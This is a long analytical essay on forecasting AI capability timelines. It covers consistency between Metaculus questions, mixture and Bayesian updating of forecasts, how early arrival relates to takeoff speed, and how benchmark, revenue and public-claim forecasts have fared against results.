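The criteria for general AI don't include all the criteria for weakly general AI. A system could pass every general AI test in the right-hand column without ever having played *Montezuma's Revenge*. It could also fail the weak criteria because its training data included ten SAT exams, which is quite likely for a model trained on much of the internet. The consistency rule therefore doesn't strictly apply, although weakly general AI will probably come first.

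The criteria also vary between versions. The February 2026 version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires the 90% average but not the 75% minimum in each field.

These are the medians on four occasions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 63 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months |
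| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

The weak median moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, although AI was improving quickly. One possible reason is that the question requires a demonstration, or a credible claim from the developers, that one system meets all the criteria. Developers gain little by keeping SAT exams out of their training data or teaching a leading model an Atari game from 1984, so the forecast depends partly on whether anyone will try to meet the criteria.

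In late October 2026, Metaculus users' combined forecast for the weak question gave a 25% chance that the answer was a date before September 23. The answer can be a past date because it is the date when developers first describe the system publicly, even if the judges decide only later that it qualifies. Many forecasters apparently thought that a qualifying system might already exist.

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked directly about a gap, the wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence. The median answer to casens' question was 42 months in November 2024. It had fallen to 33 months by October 2025 and to 28 months a year later, with a 25% chance that the gap would be under about eight months and a 25% chance that it would be nearly ten years or more.

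The October 2026 forecasts look contradictory at first. The medians for weakly general and general AI are 38 months apart, but the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding 28 months to the weakly general AI median of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. A superintelligent system should be able to pass the tests for general AI, so superintelligence shouldn't arrive before general AI.

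Most of this contradiction may come from adding medians. Both forecasts have long late tails, and a long delay in either one would make superintelligence late. If the gap doesn't depend on when weakly general AI arrives, a rough calculation from the quartiles puts the median for superintelligence around the end of 2031, about a year after the median for general AI. The forecasts could therefore be consistent, but only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the two groups may also have had different opinions.

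Another pair of forecasts is harder to defend. In October 2025, casens' question page showed a median wait from weakly general AI of 22 months for the first superintelligent *oracle* (an AI for answering questions) and 33 months for superintelligent AI. The medians alone look consistent, since a superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions as well as an oracle. But the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 months for the superintelligent AI. Users gave superintelligent AI a 75% chance of arriving within 135 months and the oracle a lower chance, which breaks the rule unless the definitions differ in some unexpected way.

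Manifold shows an expected date of 2036 for general AI, while the Metaculus median is 2030. An expected date is an average, and a long tail of late dates pulls an average later than the median, so the two sites' users may disagree by less than six years.

### Weighting different methods

A forecaster may also be unsure which method to believe. A mixture forecast combines separate forecasts made under each assumption, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is true.

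Take a target of AI that can do all desk work. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present training methods are sufficient for it. If they are, the forecaster thinks AI is 70% likely to reach the target by the end of 2032. If they aren't, the chance is 15%. Then

P(all desk work by 2032) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48

The 15% is plausible given the earlier estimates for breakthroughs. At a 7% chance a year, researchers have about a one-in-five chance of finding a new method by the end of 2029, which would leave three years to scale it up. But most of the 48% comes from the case where present methods are enough. If the forecaster lowered the probability of that case from 60% to 50%, the combined forecast would fall to about 43%.

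The weights apply to probabilities rather than to dates. If one method puts the target between 2027 and 2031 and another puts it between 2045 and 2053, averaging their medians gives a date around 2039, which is outside both ranges. A weighted mixture of the two distributions keeps both ranges and gives the years between them almost no probability.

Each method also has to have the same weight at every level. Suppose a trend-based method gives A a 90% chance by some date and B a 70% chance, while a survey-based method gives them 20% and 10%. Each method's forecasts satisfy the consistency rule. But if a forecaster weights the trend-based method at 30% for A and 70% for B, the combined forecasts are 41% for A and 52% for B, which violate the rule. This can easily happen if someone looks for the "best" method for each level separately.

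Forecasters often make a similar adjustment by judgment. In December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's version of its model had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and did not account for possible data shortages. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but lengthened both tails.

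Both forecasters also gave some weight to a much cruder method, which extrapolates AI revenue growth until that revenue makes up most of the world economy. The leading AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold per year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This date was close to the main model's, but no fast-growing technology has grown that fast for long enough to dominate the economy.

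### Revising the forecast when a lower level arrives

A mixture also shows how news about one level should change the forecast for another. Suppose the forecaster gives an Automated Coder an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if present methods are sufficient for all desk work, and a 40% chance if they aren't, since present methods could still be good enough for coding. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are sufficient for all desk work, the overall chance of an Automated Coder by that date is 64%.

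If it does, the probability that present methods are sufficient becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

and the forecast for all desk work rises to 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 56%. If the Automated Coder misses the date, the forecaster uses the chances of a miss, which are 20% and 60%:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.33

The forecast for desk work then falls to 33%. The miss moves it by 15 points and the success by only eight, because the forecaster already considered success more likely.

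This calculation changes only the probability that present methods are sufficient. It leaves the 70% and the 15% alone, although the arrival of an Automated Coder would also be evidence about how quickly AI is progressing under either assumption. Suppose the 70% becomes 80% after a success and 30% after a miss, and the 15% becomes 24% or 9%. The results are quite different:

| | Before | Automated Coder on schedule | Automated Coder late |
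|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are sufficient | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| All desk work by 2032, if only the weights change | 48% | 56% | 33% |
| All desk work by 2032, if the pace matters too | 48% | 66% | 16% |

For the forecasts to be consistent, the two possible revised forecasts must average to the original 48% when weighted by the 64% chance of success and the 36% chance of a miss, and in both rows they do. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after a success but not lower it after a miss is inconsistent and should already have a higher forecast.

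The check works only if the forecaster writes down the date and the probabilities in advance. It also requires some agreement on what counts as a success, since outsiders might mistake a very good coding assistant for an Automated Coder.

### Whether an early arrival means a fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, the gap between reaching a lower capability level and a higher one depends on when the lower level arrives. The AI Futures Project measures acceleration with a ratio, *b*, which is the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming only research taste improves. A lower *b* means faster acceleration. The model behind *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7.

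In the new model, *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Runs with this much acceleration are therefore about twice as likely as the average run to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is an older and more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. It matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each.

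These percentages describe how fast the doublings shorten, not how long the whole takeoff lasts. In 38% of the new model's runs, going from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence takes no more time than the old model's median. That share is larger mainly because the new model lets computing power keep growing during the takeoff.

The correlation has two causes. Some parameters make automation more useful both before and after the superhuman coder, so they bring the first date forward and shorten the gap. The AI Futures Project also assumed that the parameters for progress in coding and progress in research taste would be correlated. This assumption is reasonable, but because it was built into the model, the model's results are not independent evidence for it.

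The effect on the higher level's date can be large. Suppose level A will arrive in either 2028 or 2040, with equal chances, and the gap to level B is equally likely to be one year or ten:

| Level B arrives in | Gap unrelated to date | Early A usually means a short gap | Early A usually means a long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 2038 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 2041 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
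| 2050 | 25% | 40% | 10% |

All three columns use the same forecasts for A and for the gap, and have the same average date for B. But the chance that B arrives by 2030 ranges from 10% to 40%, so a forecaster who worries most about very early dates needs to account for the correlation.

Kokotajlo is not sure the model has the correlation right. Part of him suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, because developers would have accumulated vast computing power by then. The first methods to reach the relevant level would probably also use that computing power inefficiently, so AI researchers could improve them a great deal without new chips.

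Ajeya Cotra's view is closer to the model. In a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she writes that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later starting point. She adds that a slower takeoff leaves room for more acceleration before AI has automated everything.

Both could be right, because AI could be late for different reasons. If it is late because research is hard to automate and each improvement takes great effort, the same difficulties should slow the takeoff. If it is late because nobody has found the right method, a method discovered in 2040 could be run immediately in enormous data centers that already exist. Steven Byrnes' forecast of a brain-like method that goes quickly from unimpressive results to superintelligence is an example of the second case.

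Setting the correlation separately for each part of a mixture therefore seems better than choosing one for the whole forecast. If present methods are sufficient, a late Automated Coder should usually lengthen the expected gap. If they aren't, a late arrival is much weaker evidence about the gap and may even be a reason to expect a shorter one.

### What to state along with a date

Cotra also explains how a vague definition of AGI distorts the forecast gap between AGI and superintelligence. She thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version in mind. A milder version is easier to reach and leaves a longer wait until superintelligence, so these people seem to expect a slow takeoff even if they agree with everyone else about when superintelligence will arrive. In Planned Obsolescence, she therefore prefers to measure takeoff by its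 results, such as how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year.

She imagines that in mid-2028 AI automates all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a view she calls slow, AI also has to automate physical production, which takes years. She suspects that most skeptics of AI risk expect research to speed up only modestly. People with any of these views could give the same date for "AGI", so readers would learn almost nothing about their disagreement from the date alone.

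Forecasters should also state whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. In its November forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development by much. The Metaculus questions don't include this assumption. According to Longterm Wiki, the factors with the most votes in the February 2026 version included a war over Taiwan and strong US government regulation. Comparing the two kinds of forecast directly would make the forecasters' technical disagreement look larger than it is.

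A forecaster can combine forecasts with and without a slowdown into an overall forecast by weighting each by its probability. If a level has a 70% chance of arriving by a given date without a slowdown and a 25% chance with one, and a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% = 52%. The 40% is hard to estimate separately from the pace of AI development, because governments and companies are more likely to slow development if it is going fast. A slowdown would then mostly remove the earliest dates from the forecast.

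The hardest mistake to avoid is counting one trend twice. The same new model can raise time horizons, benchmark indexes, coding speed-up and revenue, so these are not four independent pieces of evidence. In the desk-work example, an Automated Coder that arrives on schedule doubles the odds that present methods are sufficient, raising the probability from 60% to 75%. If the same system also sets a record on METR's tests and the forecaster doubles the odds again, the probability rises to 86%. Most of that second increase is unjustified, because the forecaster would already expect an AI that can replace programmers to do well on programming tasks.

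Forecasts by other people cause a similar problem. Metaculus users can see METR's graph too, so averaging their median with an extrapolation of that graph gives the graph extra weight. AI also already speeds up the research behind today's trends, so a forecaster who extends the recent pace and then multiplies it by the whole current speed-up counts AI's help twice. The forecaster should adjust only for further increases in the speed-up.

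### How broad a forecast should be

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that almost everyone should spread their forecast over a very wide range of dates. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields still disagree, and a narrow forecast assigns very little probability to the other side seeing things more clearly. His second is that experts' forecasts are themselves broad, even if people remember them by a single year.

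Ord's main example is a forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the central 80% of the forecast ran from 2027 to after 2050. The forecast put a 28% chance on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. Ord thinks that a policymaker who understood all this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

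Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved to over 50% before 2029 for a similar target, while Ege Erdil gives about 20%. An equal mixture of the two still gives at least 35% before 2029. If Kokotajlo's figure is only slightly above 50%, the mixture leaves well over half of the probability for later. Ord suggests a similar procedure, writing that people could do a lot worse than a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's views.

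Such a mixture is justified only if the experts are forecasting the same thing. The three forecasts Ord has in mind were all for AI that could replace people in 99% of current remote jobs. Mixing one person's date for an Automated Coder with another's for economic transformation would also produce a broad forecast, but much of its width would come from the difference between the two targets.

A broad forecast is also hard to test. Almost nothing that happens in the next decade could show that Ord's range of three to 100 years is wrong. He could make it more informative by adding forecasts for earlier levels and stating how he would revise the later dates if those levels came early or late.

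The practical objection to a forecast that runs from the next few years into the next century is that it gives nobody a reason to take any particular action. Ord sees two ways officials might misuse such a forecast. They might choose whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Or they might wait for the uncertainty to go away, by which time he thinks only crude responses will be possible.

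For many decisions, though, a broad forecast is precise enough. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. At that probability, a precaution that helps only if AI arrives that soon is worthwhile if it would then save more than five times its cost. Someone who puts the chance at one in two would require savings of only twice the cost. The two therefore disagree only about precautions that would save between two and five times their cost.

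Ord also recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early arrival. Founding a research field or training students takes years to have an effect, but that effect can be very large. Ord once thought there was no time left to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an impact. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, because on his own forecast the book has a four-in-five chance of being in time.

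The objection is stronger for individuals. A government or a foundation can fund some work that will produce results by 2028 and some that will do so by 2040. A student deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate has to choose one option, and if a forecast gives substantial probability to both dates, either choice is risky.

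## How forecasts for different levels have turned out

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70% forecast allows for either result. If a forecaster's "70%" events really happen only 60% of the time, it takes roughly 150 resolved questions to detect that reliably, and more if the questions are related.

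No forecast that AI would reach one of the higher capability levels by a certain date has yet come true, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The only high-level forecasts that have resolved have failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's prediction as mostly false and Taelin's as false.

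These failures are weak evidence about forecasts that put AGI in 2035 or 2050. A forecast that is too early fails when its date passes without AI reaching the predicted level, but one that is too late cannot fail until AI reaches that level. Researchers can therefore check calibration only on lower targets, such as benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue.

Lower targets have the opposite bias until their deadlines pass. If a model reaches a score of 33% in 2026, a forecast of 33% by 2030 has already proved too low, but nobody can know that the forecast was too high until 2030. An early count therefore includes too many underestimates, so the fairest tests are sets of questions whose deadlines have all passed.

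### Benchmark scores and task horizons

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts in the subjects or superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI actually achieved:

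| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about things that change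 slowly.

A later survey had shorter deadlines and more optimistic respondents. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. These are the benchmark results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
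|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This is a much better record than the tournament's, though a one-year forecast is easier than a three-year one. OpenAI's o3 also appeared while the survey was open, so later respondents knew the FrontierMath score had already jumped to 24%.

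The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the panel's errors look more like the tournament's. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment there that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together solved three.

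In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, less than the four hours Naam gives. The median forecasts for when the horizon would reach eight hours were 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Panelists started from a horizon of 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. That would take about ten months if the horizon doubled every four months, and 16 months at METR's slower long-run rate. A date in 2030 implies a doubling time of nearly two years, so the median expert must have expected a sharp slowdown.

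In the same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The survey counts a commercially available system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Covering every such occupation makes the target demanding, but it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs than high-level machine intelligence does. The question resolves when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists, which could be some time after it is built.

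Both medians assume that this happens before 2100, which the median respondent considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median is later. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so a rough interpolation puts their unconditional median in the late 2050s.

The largest forecasting error so far concerns when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem. Mathematicians have not finished checking it, which could take years, but AI has reportedly solved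 hundreds of other open problems since.

### Company claims and scenarios

Public claims by well-known people have done worse than survey medians. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 claims it follows, and only one had come true. In that one, Eliezer Yudkowsky bet the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's claim about 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five claims, chosen because they drew attention, are too few to estimate anyone's success rate.

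Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

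Todd also scores his own forecasts. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so the count is weak evidence about his calibration. Some of his deadlines also hadn't passed yet, which makes underestimates of progress easier to find than overestimates.

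He blames two mistakes. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the older one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points each time will predict scores that are far too low.

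In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares how fast each measure moved with the pace predicted in its scenario, *AI 2027*. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October rather than June, as predicted in the scenario, but its annualized revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Overall, the AI Futures Project estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

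The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. The median of the individual predictions is 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84% it would run from spring 2027 to mid-2028. The grade for time horizons also depends on the comparison used. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the authors' original graph, which contained an error.

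One of the lower grades was for how much AI was speeding up research. According to a clarification on Second Thoughts, the grade was low mostly because the forecasters had decided their estimate of the speed-up at the *start* of the scenario was too high. By November 2026, the speed-up at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario, which the AI Futures Project's newer model had not predicted either. Revenue was further ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

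In October, Todd estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario describes the course that its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later, so the slower pace does not show that their forecasts were too early.

### Effects in the world

Epoch AI quotes a remark by Dwarkesh Patel that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If that were generally true, forecasts of benchmarks would be too low or about right, and forecasts of effects on the economy and society would be too high. Few forecasts of such effects have resolved:

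| Effect | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% (panel median) | 5.7% | Too low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Too low |
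| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey median) | about 0.6% | Too high |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None | Right |
| AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 | Yes (Altman) | No | Too high |
| A rise in AI propaganda by 2026 | Yes (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Little sign of it | Too high |

The adoption result is from Todd. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reports the forecast, which is the panel's median for the share of working hours. The panel's next figure was 8% for 2027. The $16 billion forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure would have raised typical forecasts only to about $19 billion.

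These results do not support the suggestion as it stands. People underestimated how much companies and workers would use AI and pay for it, which are both effects in the world. The overestimates were about attitudes, propaganda and jobs, and two of the three came from individuals. Perhaps people underestimate changes that one customer can decide to make and overestimate changes that a whole institution or population must make. Seven cases are too few to establish that, especially since two of them measure nearly the same revenue. The correct forecast of no large change in GDP and employment is also weak evidence, because that forecast is right in most years regardless of how well the forecaster understands AI.

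The best-known forecast about jobs also shows how a grader can change the target. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice about training did assume that AI would replace radiologists, but his date was for a capability, and the number of radiologists measures deployment. AI could have read scans better than radiologists by 2021 without replacing any of them.

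Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is often cited as a reason to trust his later forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits it with getting nearly everything right. The essay overestimated progress in some areas and underestimated it in others, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, where AI beat people in 2022 instead of 2025 as predicted. The record is impressive, but readers know about the essay because it did well. Many people made forecasts in 2021, and the most accurate ones would look good partly through luck.

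### A target met by the letter

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark. The institute runs ForecastBench, which gives people and AI systems the same questions and scores their answers as events happen. If someone had predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters by 2026, this result would seem to prove them right.

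It did not. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, had already objected to such claims. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data, which suits machines, while the long-range questions that need more judgment are still open.

Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Some questions come from prediction markets, and the test shows forecasters the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters scored by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. A system with no forecasting skill could therefore come close to the superforecasters on these questions by repeating the price.

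Results from the forecasting site Metaculus have not settled the dispute. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won the site's seasonal tournament in September and that others came second and fifth. In a separate contest, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The lead had been 20 points in the spring of 2025. The latest lead is far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

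So AI has met the target if "match" means no detectable difference between teams on short-term questions, but not if it means doing as well as the best individual. Nobody knows whether AI has met it for questions about the distant future. More results of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, which is about what the target was.

The same could happen with AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a system could satisfy Metaculus' definition of AGI and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A forecasting question can also become unanswerable. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category.

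### How far a record carries upward

Errors in forecasts for lower levels matter for higher levels when both forecasts use the same growth rate. Someone who assumed that time horizons double every 196 days, then finds they double every 131, should shorten the predicted wait by a third for every level they dated from that trend. Todd's habit of choosing a midpoint between two trends is an error of this kind, and it would have made all of his trend-based dates too late.

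We can also use forecasting records to decide whose judgment to prefer. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. Multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' favors the experts by about 65 to one. But the four outcomes are closely related, since the same advances in language models produced all of them. If we count them as a single piece of evidence of average strength, the ratio is only about three to one.

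Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts said 9% and the superforecasters 1%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, weighting them three to one in the experts' favor gives 7%, and weighting them 65 to one gives almost 9%. Both groups had underestimated AI, and weighting can't correct an error they share, because the combined forecast can't exceed the experts' 9% however good their relative record is.

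More often, people with different views about higher levels have similar records at forecasting benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about existential risk. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about AGI, because they disagree about how much those scores show, which no benchmark result can settle.

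The forecast for solving an open mathematics problem suggests that correcting every date by the same amount would be a mistake. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to solve such a problem three years after reaching high-level machine intelligence. AI now seems to have solved one first, so the researchers had the order wrong as well as the pace. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, 24 years after the panel answered. If AI is improving twice as fast as the experts assumed, and the whole wait depends on that pace, the median should move to 2038. If half of the wait is instead for abilities that no current test measures and that improve no faster than expected, the median should move only to 2044.

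Todd's rule about company leaders is ambiguous in the same way. If something forecast to take six months takes 18, the forecast is off by a year, or by a factor of three. In January 2026, Amodei estimated one to two years for AI at the level of Nobel laureates. Adding a year makes that two to three years, while tripling it makes it three to six. Short-term claims aren't enough to tell which correction applies to longer ones. Company leaders could help by predicting intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic for not doing so, and puts the chance that its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 comes true at about 6%.

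Even excellent forecasting records mostly cover events a few months away. Superforecasters became known for predicting events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Some AGI forecasts look decades ahead. Skill at ordinary questions also doesn't always carry over to unusual ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen *if* something else does.

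The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have changed their broader forecasts only a little. In the summer of 2025 and again the next spring, they rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters may have moved more because they were correcting the larger error. But a small change would also be expected from people who think benchmarks are weak evidence of AI's eventual importance.
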